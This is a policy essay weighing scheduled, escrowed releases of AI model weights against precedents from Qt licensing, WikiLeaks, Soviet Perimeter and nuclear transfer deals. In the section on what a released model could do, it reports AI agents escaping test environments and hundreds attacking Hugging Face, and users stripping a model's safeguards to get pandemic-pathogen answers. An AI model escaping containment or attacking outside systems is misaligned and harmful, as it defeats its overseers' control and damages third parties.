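The closest working precedent involves Qt, a toolkit for building software applications. Its owner sells commercial licences and also publishes a free edition. KDE, a community that makes free desktop software, depends on the free edition. In 1998, KDE's association and Qt's original owner, Trolltech, created the KDE Free Qt Foundation to keep that edition available. KDE says the agreements stay valid through a buy-out, merger or bankruptcy. Qt has since passed to Nokia and then to Digia, which set up the company that now owns it.

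Under the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015), the company has already granted the Foundation a permanent right to release Qt under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use the code in closed products without paying. The Foundation can use this right if, for example, twelve months pass after the company releases a version of Qt without a free equivalent. It must first give at least three months' notice, and it can't go ahead if the company fixes the problem by then.

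Each side appoints two board members, and KDE's votes decide a tie, so the company's votes can't block action. The company also agreed in advance that money would not make up for a breach and that a court could order it to comply.

The penalty is similar to opening old deposits. The licence covers free editions, outside contributions and work the company has already published, so the Foundation would mostly be relicensing code it can already see. Competitors could then build closed products on that code without buying a commercial licence. The text does not clearly cover a version released only to paying customers.

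In January 2020, the company announced that only paying customers would get its long-term-support releases. That April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), who represented KDE on the Foundation's board, told the KDE community in *Qt, Open Source and corona* that the company was considering holding back all releases for twelve months because of the pandemic's economic effects. He reported that the company would reconsider only in return for concessions. That September, he wrote in his *Annual Report about the KDE Free Qt Foundation* that KDE's representatives had repeatedly resisted pressure to accept far-reaching changes at short notice.

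The first restricted release was Qt 5.15.3. KDE developers disagreed about whether the clause covered such minor versions. Astals Cid (2022) thought it did and put the deadline at 4 March 2022 (*Qt 5.15 LTS and KDE-Qt agreement*). Phoronix reports that the company published the free version one day short of a year after the commercial one (*Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source*) and did the same with 5.15.6 (*Qt 5.15.6 LTS Open-Source Version Released*). The last version in the series, 5.15.19, went to customers on 19 May 2025 (Qt Project, 2025, *Qt 5.15.19 LTS Commercial released*), and the free version followed on 19 May 2026 (Sundqvist, 2026, *Qt 5.15.19 Opensource released*).

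The company has thus met a twelve-month deadline repeatedly, and the Foundation appears never to have used its right. This is encouraging, but a year-old set of bug fixes is worth far less than a year's lead in AI. The company also took almost all the time it was allowed, which suggests that a maximum delay can easily become the normal one.

### WikiLeaks and Perimeter

Qt's deadline and penalty are public, but WikiLeaks kept the terms of its arrangement secret, if it had one. In late July 2010, days after publishing tens of thousands of leaked US military reports from Afghanistan, it posted a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted file named "insurance". The Register's *Wikileaks publishes encrypted 'insurance' file* (2010) reported speculation that WikiLeaks would publish the passphrase if the United States acted against its spokesman, Julian Assange. WikiLeaks told the Associated Press (2010) that it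 did not discuss security procedures.

*Time-lock encryption* says that people generally assume WikiLeaks left the key to its encrypted file with supporters. Any of them could have leaked it early, and if there was only one, that person could have lost it or refused to act. British police arrested Assange in December 2010 and again in 2019, but no key to the file is publicly known. Outsiders can't tell whether the holders thought the release condition had not been met, lost the key, or never existed. A recipient of model weights would face the same uncertainty unless it knew what would trigger the release and who held the key.

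A different WikiLeaks file did open by accident. In February 2011, two Guardian journalists published a book containing a passphrase that Assange had given one of them for a file of unredacted US diplomatic cables. The Guardian said it had understood that the passphrase was temporary. But copies of the encrypted file were circulating online, and by the end of August people had worked out that the passphrase opened them. WikiLeaks published the full set of about 251,000 cables on 2 September. Custodians of weights would need to know exactly what each key opens, because existing copies still open with the old key after it is changed.

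On 31 August, during this episode, WikiLeaks posted another encrypted file and promised the key "at the appropriate moment", according to *WikiLeaks releases mystery file* (2011). That trigger is too vague to commit WikiLeaks to releasing the key.

The Soviet Union built a dead-man system for nuclear war called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described it as only partly automatic. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the high command, officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch. They could then send up rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

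Nobody has used Perimeter in war, so its safeguards are untested in the situation they were built for. Still, an agreement to release weights could copy its requirement for more than one sign of trouble. Custodians might need both a missing receipt and confirmation from a neutral inspector before releasing the weights. Human judgement is a weaker safeguard here than in Perimeter because the sharer would have time to bribe or threaten the custodians, so the agreement should leave them little to decide. Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, but an acceleration clause can't deter a sharer who doesn't know about it, so everyone it was meant to restrain would have to know its terms.

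### False alarms and blocked signals

A sharer may miss a signal for innocent reasons. Prost (2026) explains in *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* that a short wait may hand over the assets of someone travelling or in hospital, while a long one delays every genuine inheritance. Suppose an honest sharer has a 2 percent chance each month of missing its deadline because of a failed transfer or a cyberattack. Over five years, the chance of at least one miss is 70 percent. If a grace period let the sharer fix nine out of ten misses, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to 11 percent, which is still high because a release is irreversible.

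Longer grace periods make an accidental release less likely but give a dishonest sharer more time to attack the custodians. The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for AI agents that outlive their owners, offers a compromise. It treats longer silence as stronger evidence of death and allows less time for objections when the evidence is strong. Custodians of weights could similarly act within days if the sharer announced that it was stopping, but wait several weeks if it had simply gone quiet.

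The protocol also lets any authenticated signal from the owner cancel a claim of death. Custodians should not copy that rule, because a sharer that reneges can still send messages. Only making the missing deposit should stop the release. The custodians would also have to check the deposit's contents, since otherwise the sharer could stop the release by sending a file of random data.

The recipient has a reason to block genuine deposits, because doing so could give it eleven models early, the newest by eleven months. It could cut the sharer's connection or bribe whoever signs the receipts. Prost's inheritance protocol has a similar weakness. The owner can stop a mistaken release by making a transaction during a deliberation period, but an attacker could pay the blockchain's operators to leave that transaction out. A sharer would need several ways to deliver, including carrying disks to a neutral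 custodian, and the recipient should not be the only party able to sign for deposits.

Charging people for false claims also creates a way to cheat. In an earlier version of Prost's protocol, witnesses put up money when they report a death, and the owner gets it if the account is later used. An owner could give an accomplice the key to an almost empty account to collect that money. A sharer could similarly try waiting for the recipient to complain and then depositing the model at the last minute. The recipient should therefore pay nothing for a complaint that was true when made.

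### Attacks and extortion

Outsiders may also want the release. A criminal group or third country could disable the sharer's systems and wait for the custodians to publish the weights. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* acknowledges that its safeguards reduce, but don't remove, the equivalent incentive to murder the owner. Releasing the weights only to the named recipient would give outsiders less to gain, but this doesn't suit a schedule meant for public release.

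The sharer could also use the arrangement for extortion. A company that had arranged to publish all its recent models if it went silent, as a guard against its own collapse, could warn its government that a raid or shutdown order would put dangerous weights on the internet. Many people interpreted the WikiLeaks insurance file as this kind of threat. An agreement could prevent such threats by excluding lawful closures from the triggers, but custodians abroad would then have to judge whether a closure was lawful.

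A plain time lock avoids both problems, because attacking the sharer does not change the release date. The 2022 Protocol Labs Research talk *A dead man's full-yet-responsible-disclosure system* applies this to researchers who find security flaws and fear that someone will silence them before they can publish. Once a researcher has time-locked the report, silencing the researcher can't stop it from coming out. The drawback for weights is that a missed deposit does not trigger an early release.

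### When the old models no longer matter

Acceleration deters least when the sharer expects a decisive lead. Suppose it deploys a decisive model on 1 June 2029 without depositing it. The custodians wait two weeks, then release the eleven models from July 2028 to May 2029. In the invented case, this costs the sharer $330 million, but a breakthrough raises the gain from withholding to $1 billion. The real penalty could be even smaller, since the new model might make the old ones almost worthless to the sharer. The threat is therefore weak in the most important round, as it is for the last discovery in Stafford and Trager's pact.

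The clause would still help the recipient, which would get the May model in mid-June instead of waiting until 1 May 2030. If it had enough chips, it could use that model to speed up its own research while the sharer's advantage was new. This might not help much if the June model were far better than May's.

A sharer that saw the breakthrough coming could stop depositing in March to keep its spring models out of the release. But the recipient would then get the February model and a clear warning more than two months before the decisive model was in use.

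## Have rival states kept scheduled transfers of strategic technology?

No state has promised to give a rival its AI models on a schedule, so the nearest evidence comes from other strategic technologies. Since the 1980s, governments have offered or agreed to hand over missile defences, mining equipment, reactors, fuel oil and uranium. Of five prominent cases, only one completed its deliveries, one collapsed after eight years, two never made a delivery, and one has a stockpile that nobody is known to have used. Because these cases aren't a random sample, they can suggest why deliveries succeed or fail, but not how often.

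### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The Nuclear Museum explains that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, distrusted it because a working shield would let the United States strike first. Reagan tried to reassure him by offering to share the technology.

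Reagan's offer came with a rough timetable, which he set out in a letter of 25 July 1986. Until the end of 1991, both countries would limit themselves to the research and testing allowed by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country that then wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, either country could deploy on six months' notice. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State* confirms that this proposal still stood after the two leaders met at Reykjavik that October.

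Under these terms, a decision to deploy would oblige the United States only to offer a plan. The United States would keep the technology, write the plan and be free to deploy alone 30 months later if the talks failed. Reagan's second term would also end in January 1989, so a different president would have to keep the promise.

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the idea seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* relays a New York Times account in which Gorbachev told Reagan, "I don't believe you're going to share it."

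Gorbachev wanted a restriction that would start immediately. According to the American record of the final session, the Reagan Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he insisted on confining SDI testing to laboratories. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. The National Security Archive (2006), which published Soviet and American documents from the meeting, concludes that abolishing nuclear weapons there would have taken "an exceptional level of trust".

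SDI never produced a shield to share, so no one can know whether the United States would have kept its word. But Gorbachev's response shows that a promise of future technology can be worth almost nothing to a rival that already doubts the promiser. He had good reason to judge the offer by American export policy, which restricted even much less sensitive goods. A state that restricts chip exports to a rival while promising to send it model weights would face the same objection.

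### Compulsory sharing under the Law of the Sea

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea went further by making technology transfer a legal duty in mining the deep seabed beyond any country's waters. An international body, the Authority, would grant mining contracts and run its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would start without the equipment or expertise that companies in rich countries had.

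Under Annex III of the Convention, published by the United Nations, every mining contract had to include a promise to share technology with the Enterprise. The procedure was as follows:

1. An applicant for a contract described its equipment and methods to the Authority.
2. If the Enterprise could not buy equally good technology on the open market on fair terms, the Authority could request the contractor's.
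3. The contractor had to license it on fair and reasonable commercial terms, along with manuals, training and technical help.
4. If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could go to binding arbitration. A contractor whose offer was unfair had 45 days to improve it.
5. A contractor that broke its promise could face a fine or lose its contract.

The drafters also anticipated that a contractor might say someone else owned the technology. The contractor then had to obtain a written assurance that the owner would also supply it to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked. Without that assurance, the contractor could not use the technology in its mining. A similar restriction appears in the proposal for chips that would not run a model until the sharer had deposited it. The contractor's duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

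The contractor would still have held the technology when the request came, so it could have refused and risked the penalty. Article 302 of the Convention also said that no state had to supply information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A similar clause in an agreement on model weights would give a state grounds to withhold them.

The United States never had to use the exception, because it refused to sign. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan listed "mandatory transfer of private technology" among his objections. The conference had adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the majority could not make the countries that had the technology join. According to Reagan, the countries that voted against it or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's output.

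Negotiations to bring in the industrial countries began in 1990. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, an official history of the talks, lists technology transfer among nine difficult issues and notes that commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century. In July 1994 the United Nations adopted the resulting agreement, which cancelled the compulsory rule. The Enterprise would have to buy technology on the open market or form joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask mining companies and their governments for help, but it could no longer punish a contractor for refusing to license its technology. The agreement also ended governments' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine.

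An agreement cancelled the technology-sharing rule less than four months before the Convention took effect, so no company ever had to hand anything over. The United States still did not join, which suggests that technology transfer was not the only obstacle. The Convention had a fairly strict exit clause: a member had to give a year's notice and still meet obligations it had already incurred. But the clause could not protect the sharing rule from states that never joined, or from a renegotiation that the members accepted. The cancellation came twelve years after the Convention's text was adopted. An AI agreement whose first deposit came within weeks would give opponents much less time to rewrite it.

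### Oil and reactors for North Korea

North Korea did receive some of what the United States promised it. In October 1994, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme in exchange for energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the text as the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). It linked each side's steps:

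| Stage | What North Korea would do | What the United States would arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freeze its graphite reactors under IAEA monitoring | Already have given written assurances |
| Within three months | Maintain the freeze | Start deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| Once much of the reactor project was complete | Satisfy the IAEA about all its nuclear material | Then deliver the key nuclear components |
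| Target date of 2003 | Finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete | Complete about 2,000 megawatts of new reactors |

The oil deliveries started on time. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea* (1995) dates the first one to 17 January 1995, four days before the deadline. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the schedule was 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that, so 3.65 million tons would have been due by October 2002. Later shipments were often late, partly because the US Congress had to approve money for them every year.

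The reactors fell much further behind. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to "facilitate arrangements" for financing and building them. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would try to provide one from the United States, subject to Congress's approval. He could make that promise sincerely and still be unable to keep it. An international consortium, KEDO, took charge of the two reactors and the oil.

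In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that North Korea denied having admitted this, then conceded that the programme existed. In November, KEDO suspended its oil shipments. In December, North Korea said it would restart its frozen facilities and expelled the IAEA's inspectors. In January 2003, it declared that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By then, the first new reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008, five years late. KEDO abandoned the project in 2006, a few months before North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

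Who broke the agreement first is disputed, since North Korea could complain about years of delay and the United States about the secret programme. How easily both sides could leave matters more for the design of a commitment. The United States and its partners controlled the oil and the reactor parts, while North Korea still had its old reactors and their spent fuel. Both sides undid the eight-year-old arrangement in less than three months.

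The oil deliveries lasted longer than the reactor plan because they came in small shipments, each of which gave North Korea a reason to continue the freeze. The reactor project would have provided most of its value at the end, after North Korea had let inspectors examine its past nuclear activities, so both sides had a reason to stall before the most important step. A monthly release of weights resembles the oil deliveries while progress is steady, but a decisive model would be like the reactors because the sharer would have the strongest reason to stop just before handing it over.

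### Russian weapons uranium in American reactors

Russia kept a much larger promise. In February 1993, it agreed to sell the United States, over 20 years, 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from surplus nuclear weapons. Plants in Russia would first dilute it into ordinary reactor fuel. This lowered the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 90 percent to below 5 percent, which is too low for a bomb.

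The buyer was USEC, an American government corporation that became a private company in 1998. It sold the fuel to power companies. The first shipment arrived in 1995 and the last in December 2013, by which time Russia had delivered fuel from all 500 tonnes. At the official rate of 25 kilograms per warhead, 500 tonnes was enough for 20,000 warheads. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the period, and Russia earned roughly $17 billion.

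Russia, not a neutral custodian, held the uranium until shipment and could stop deliveries at any time. It did so in 1998 because of a dispute over payment. The value of reactor fuel comes from both the natural uranium and the work of enriching it, and USEC paid directly only for the enrichment. Russia was supposed to recover the value of the natural uranium separately, but American law limited how much it could sell in the United States, and prices were low. The two governments settled the dispute in 1999. The United States spent $325 million on uranium from past deliveries, and three Western companies agreed to buy uranium from future ones. Shipments then resumed.

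Russia's creditors might also have disrupted the deal by seizing the uranium or the payments through American courts. In June 2000, Clinton signed an executive order that protected this property from seizure. Like the legal immunity in the Algiers Accords, the order kept outsiders from blocking a transfer that both governments wanted.

The 1998 stoppage is useful evidence because much else stayed the same, including the uranium and the governments. Shipments stopped when payment broke down and resumed once the parties had repaired it. Russia needed the money and had far more weapons uranium than it needed for any purpose. The United States got cheap fuel and knew the material was out of reach of thieves. Inspectors from each country could also check what the other did with the uranium.

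Russia gave up little military advantage, however, because it kept a large arsenal and the diluted fuel gave American forces no new capability. The agreement also didn't have to survive the worst period in relations, since the last shipment arrived about three months before Russia annexed Crimea. The programme is therefore a poor precedent for handing over a model that gives its owner a decisive lead, though it is a good one for selling older models the owner no longer needs.

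### A fuel bank outside its donors' control

The international fuel bank in Kazakhstan comes closest to escrow. It is meant to assure countries that they can buy reactor fuel even if a supplier cuts them off for political reasons, so they don't need enrichment plants that could also make bomb material. The IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010. Donors contributed about $150 million, and in late 2019 the agency received 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years.

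The uranium sits at a metallurgical plant in the city of Oskemen, but it belongs to the IAEA. The donors cannot ask for it back, and Kazakhstan has no right to sell it. A country can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

- A disruption has cut off fuel for its nuclear power plant, and it can't get a replacement on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the agency's board is not considering any problem with its inspections.
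- It has an agreement in force that lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material.

The IAEA's director general decides whether the country qualifies. The country then pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency replace the fuel.

No country is known to have bought fuel from the bank. That doesn't necessarily mean the bank has failed, because its existence might discourage suppliers from cutting anyone off. But no crisis has tested whether the fuel would leave Oskemen, especially if a powerful state objected. Although this hasn't happened, such a state could try to get the IAEA's board to examine the buyer's inspection record, which would block the sale under the second condition even if nobody had proved a violation.

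A state can also block a delivery in transit. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the uranium would normally have to cross Russia or China. The IAEA signed transit agreements with both before it opened the bank. Russia keeps a separate 120-tonne reserve for the agency's use at Angarsk in Siberia. A Russian government willing to break its agreement could refuse to let that uranium leave the country. The stock in Kazakhstan is less directly under the control of a major supplier.

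Even so, the bank has never had to restrain an owner that changed its mind. Donors gave money, and the suppliers provided 90 tonnes of a product they sell every year. The bank's rules offer a model for custody, but they don't show whether a custodian could resist a state trying to recover a decisive advantage.

### Why some deliveries happened

Russia probably kept delivering its uranium mainly because it was paid for each shipment, which let each side limit its losses if the other stopped. However, payment alone is not enough. The Law of the Sea Convention would have required companies to transfer technology on fair commercial terms, but their governments rejected the rule, partly because it was compulsory.

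Mutual benefit at each step helped in Russia and, for eight years, in North Korea. The steps were easier to check in Russia because inspectors could measure how much uranium entered the dilution plants, and the resulting fuel arrived in the United States. In North Korea, the United States supplied oil in return for restraint, which it could never observe completely. Once it believed that North Korea was cheating, it saw no further purpose in supplying the oil.

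Only the fuel bank placed the goods in the custody of someone other than their owner. Reagan's offer would have left everything with the United States, and the United States and its allies ran KEDO and could agree to suspend its oil deliveries. But the uranium purchase succeeded without independent custody, so a custodian is unnecessary when the owner wants the sale. No case tests whether a custodian is enough to ensure delivery if the owner is unwilling.

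Several of these transfers were easier because the items had little strategic value. Fuel oil could not help North Korea overtake the United States, and reactor fuel was of no military use to a country that already had thousands of warheads. The missile shield was the only item whose transfer might have changed which superpower was stronger, and its recipient found that offer the hardest to believe. In the inequality for reneging, low strategic value keeps *W* small, and regular payments raise *C*.

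The successful case combined payment, mutual benefit and low strategic value, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A cautious design would copy all three where possible, for example by paying the sharer for each verified deposit. Such payments could keep routine transfers on schedule. No precedent suggests that they would be enough for a decisive model, so the agreement would have to rely on custody or encryption put in place before the sharer knew the model was decisive.

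### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, as their precedent for technology sharing. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. Stafford and Trager recount that countries without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those that had them, and demanded something in return. From 1967, the superpowers added provisions on civilian technology. Article IV commits the treaty's members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

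Stafford and Trager argue that this fits their model. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of the objecting countries could build nuclear weapons within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to make concessions. Most other countries were too far behind to gain much from a race and could benefit from help with nuclear energy.

In a 2014 study that Stafford and Trager discuss, Swango argues that the treaty was not a trade, because the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share nuclear technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of assistance was still essential to persuading the other countries to accept the treaty. Both claims could be true, since a promise can win support for a treaty even if the country making it has not decided how much to deliver.

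The effects of the bargain are also hard to isolate. Stafford and Trager point out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have them. They acknowledge that alliances contributed to this, because a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. Some research they cite finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the NPT makes a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers required countries to join non-proliferation agreements in order to receive assistance, which gave countries a clearer reason to join.

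The NPT is good evidence that leading states will share valuable technology in return for restraint, possibly for decades, but weak evidence that a transfer schedule can be guaranteed. Article IV doesn't specify any reactor, quantity, delivery date or custodian, and each supplier can still decide whether to approve an export, so a recipient that got less than it expected would find it hard to prove a breach.

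The nuclear powers also shared reactors and medical applications, which were less dangerous than the weapons technology they kept. They did not offer the designs of older bombs, whereas releasing AI weights after twelve months would hand over an earlier version of the strategic technology itself. Stafford and Trager suggest that an AI leader could share all its research up to a certain date, which is close to a fixed lag, but the NPT contains no such arrangement.

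Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits members to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. It is the treaty's one promise that would take away the nuclear powers' strategic advantage, but Stafford and Trager note that the treaty sets no timeframe for it. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

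Nuclear goods are scarce and physical, so when Russia shipped a tonne of uranium, it had one tonne less. Whoever shares model weights keeps a copy and loses only exclusivity. Recipients can also copy the weights and pass them on almost for free. This makes payment on delivery harder to sustain in a public release, because people have little reason to pay for a file that another recipient is giving away.

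Model weights are easier to hold in custody than uranium, however, because they are easy to copy. The fuel bank took about nine years to go from approval to a full stock, and its builders needed a secure site, guards and permission to move 90 tonnes of uranium. A custodian of weights can keep encrypted copies on ordinary disks in several countries.

A supplier of nuclear technology also keeps some influence after delivery, because reactors need fuel, spare parts and expert maintenance. Inspectors can also count the uranium at a declared site. A sharer of model weights, however, cannot take them back or verify that the recipient has deleted every copy, so it may demand proof of the recipient's restraint before each release. The recipient is better protected after delivery than North Korea was in 2002, because the sharer cannot switch off a model running on the recipient's own chips if a dispute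 arises later.

Delays reduce the value of model weights much faster than that of enriched uranium. Uranium stays useful for decades, so it kept its value when Russia interrupted a sale in 1998. If a recipient would otherwise trail by 20 months, a twelve-month schedule gets it each model 8 months sooner, so a model that arrives 8 months late is no better than what the recipient has already built. With a five-year delay like that of the North Korean reactors, a January 2027 model due in January 2028 would arrive in January 2033.

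A party that has promised to share model weights can defeat the purpose of that promise with delays that would be minor in a nuclear agreement. Compensation or a later delivery date might make up for a late uranium shipment, but neither restores the months that a recipient of weights has lost.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What was promised | Who held it | Delivery trigger | Could the owner stop it? | What happened |
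|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 1986 | A plan to share the benefits of SDI | The United States | An American decision to deploy | Yes, at every stage | Gorbachev disbelieved the offer, and no agreement followed |
| Seabed mining, 1982–1994 | Mining technology on fair commercial terms | Mining companies and other owners | A request by the Authority when the market could not supply it | Yes, at the risk of penalties | Governments cancelled the rule before it took effect |
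| North Korea, 1994–2006 | 500,000 tons of oil a year and two reactors | The United States and its KEDO partners | Dates and North Korean compliance | Yes | Oil flowed until 2002, but KEDO never finished the reactors |
| Russian uranium, 1993–2013 | Fuel diluted from 500 tonnes of weapons uranium | Russia, until shipment | Scheduled orders, with payment | Yes, and Russia did so temporarily | Russia completed the deliveries |
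| Kazakhstan fuel bank, since 2019 | Emergency access to a 90-tonne fuel reserve | The IAEA, at a site in Kazakhstan | A supply disruption, if the buyer meets the conditions | The original owners cannot, but the IAEA can refuse | No country is known to have used it |

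## Should anyone be able to stop a release?

The International Atomic Energy Agency can refuse a sale from its fuel bank if the buyer's inspection record is in doubt. An agreement to release model weights might need someone with a similar power, because a year is long enough to discover that a model is more dangerous than it first seemed, and after the release it would be too late to act. But a stop clause also gives a sharer that wants to renege a lawful way to withhold the model.

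Models that are more dangerous to release also tend to be more valuable to keep. For example, a model that can break into well-defended networks is risky to publish, but it is also worth more to the sharer if kept private. A strong safety argument against release therefore doesn't show that the sharer is sincere.

### What a released model could do

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. These were closed models, so the attack doesn't show what today's open-weight models can do. But on a twelve-month schedule, the weights of a model first used that July would be due for release in July 2027.

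MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports a milder incident in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Attacks may also be getting cheaper. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites AISI's estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those figures cover only the advertised price of running the model, not the attacker's labour or equipment.

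Users can sometimes strip a released model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. People disagree about whether such an answer would help much. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the main obstacles to biological and similar weapons are hands-on expertise, laboratory access and materials.

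The usual reply is that a twelve-month-old model adds little to what is already public. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, an equivalent would typically have been public for five to eight months by the time the release is due. Stopping the release would then deny the recipient the model, while attackers could still get the same ability elsewhere.

Stopping a release could also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to analyse the logs because the logs contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. According to aicentral's *Cui Bono*, more than 270 companies backed a letter that summer against early restrictions on open weights. The letter, which Microsoft and others published, argues that wide access lets more people find and fix weaknesses.

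This reply fails if the model is far more capable than any public model. A sensible stop clause would therefore require evidence that the model can do serious harm that no public model can. That test would prevent most unnecessary stops, but it would still allow stops for the models the sharer most wanted to keep.

### What the delay buys

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns the argument into a mathematical model of a laboratory with four choices. It can keep a model closed, give selected defenders early access and publish later, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with few restrictions. The choice affects three groups:

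- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can eventually find a substitute for a withheld model by stealing it, distilling it or using a foreign release.
- Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public.
- Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many lack the resources to find a substitute.

In the model, the first and last groups have a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. In the main example, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take 1.43. The model then adds up the benefits of access and subtracts the harm from attacks. For open releases, it also subtracts a one-time penalty because nobody can reverse them.

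Its main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster. This alone doesn't justify publishing, because misuse by opportunistic attackers or an irreversible disaster could outweigh the benefit to defenders. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 6.8 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. With a wider range of assumptions, permanent control did best in 32.3 percent of combinations.

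A guaranteed delayed release is closest to early access for defenders. The delay gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the release. The chance of this is

*d* ÷ (*d* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*d* + *a*)*y*))

where *y* is the delay in years, and *d* and *a* are the yearly rates at which defenders deploy protection and adversaries find substitutes. The main example sets *d* at 2.5, which means about five months on average, and *a* at 0.95. A three-month delay then succeeds 42 percent of the time, a twelve-month delay 70 percent and a two-year delay 72 percent. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast (*d* = 0.5, *a* = 4), a twelve-month delay succeeds only 11 percent of the time.

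Even so, the best delay in the main example is 1.72 years, because waiting also postpones opportunistic misuse and the irreversible cost. That figure is close to the model's two-year maximum. The paper warns against treating it as a recommendation, and nobody has measured the rates used in the model.

The paper recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested patches, instead of the calendar. This is good advice for a laboratory that wants to publish, but the paper's model assumes that the laboratory can commit to its announced policy. A laboratory that wanted to keep its weights private could delay meeting the milestones. The paper notes that a laboratory profits from restricting access and may ignore the harm to defenders, so it may restrict more than is good for society. A fixed date is less flexible, but it removes the opportunity to delay release in this way.

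### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

The policy proposal closest to a guaranteed public release makes each release depend on a safety test. In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent evaluation before release. In return, the laboratories would get an antitrust safe harbour, a legal exemption that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation, according to Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*.

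The Manhattan Institute describes the releases as "capable open-weight versions" of the laboratories' models, which seems to allow something weaker than what customers use. The released models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute argues that such models exist but concedes that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow.

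The obvious penalty for missing a release would be losing the safe harbour. That protection has some value because, according to Holland & Knight, existing exemptions only partly cover such cooperation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a separate bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring work on AI security. If Congress passed that bill without requiring releases, laboratories would have less reason to accept the Manhattan Institute's trade.

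Like other penalties, losing the safe harbour would deter a laboratory least when it had pulled far ahead and could do without the protection. To discourage leaving further, Congress could make the exemption for past cooperation depend on finishing the releases already due, though this is a suggestion and not a reported part of the proposal.

The institute's summary calls the evaluation independent but doesn't name an evaluator. CAISI, the government's testing centre, is one candidate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must test each frontier model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. The review warns that the strength of this rule depends on CAISI's staffing. It also suggests that a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than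 a new industry of private evaluators, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

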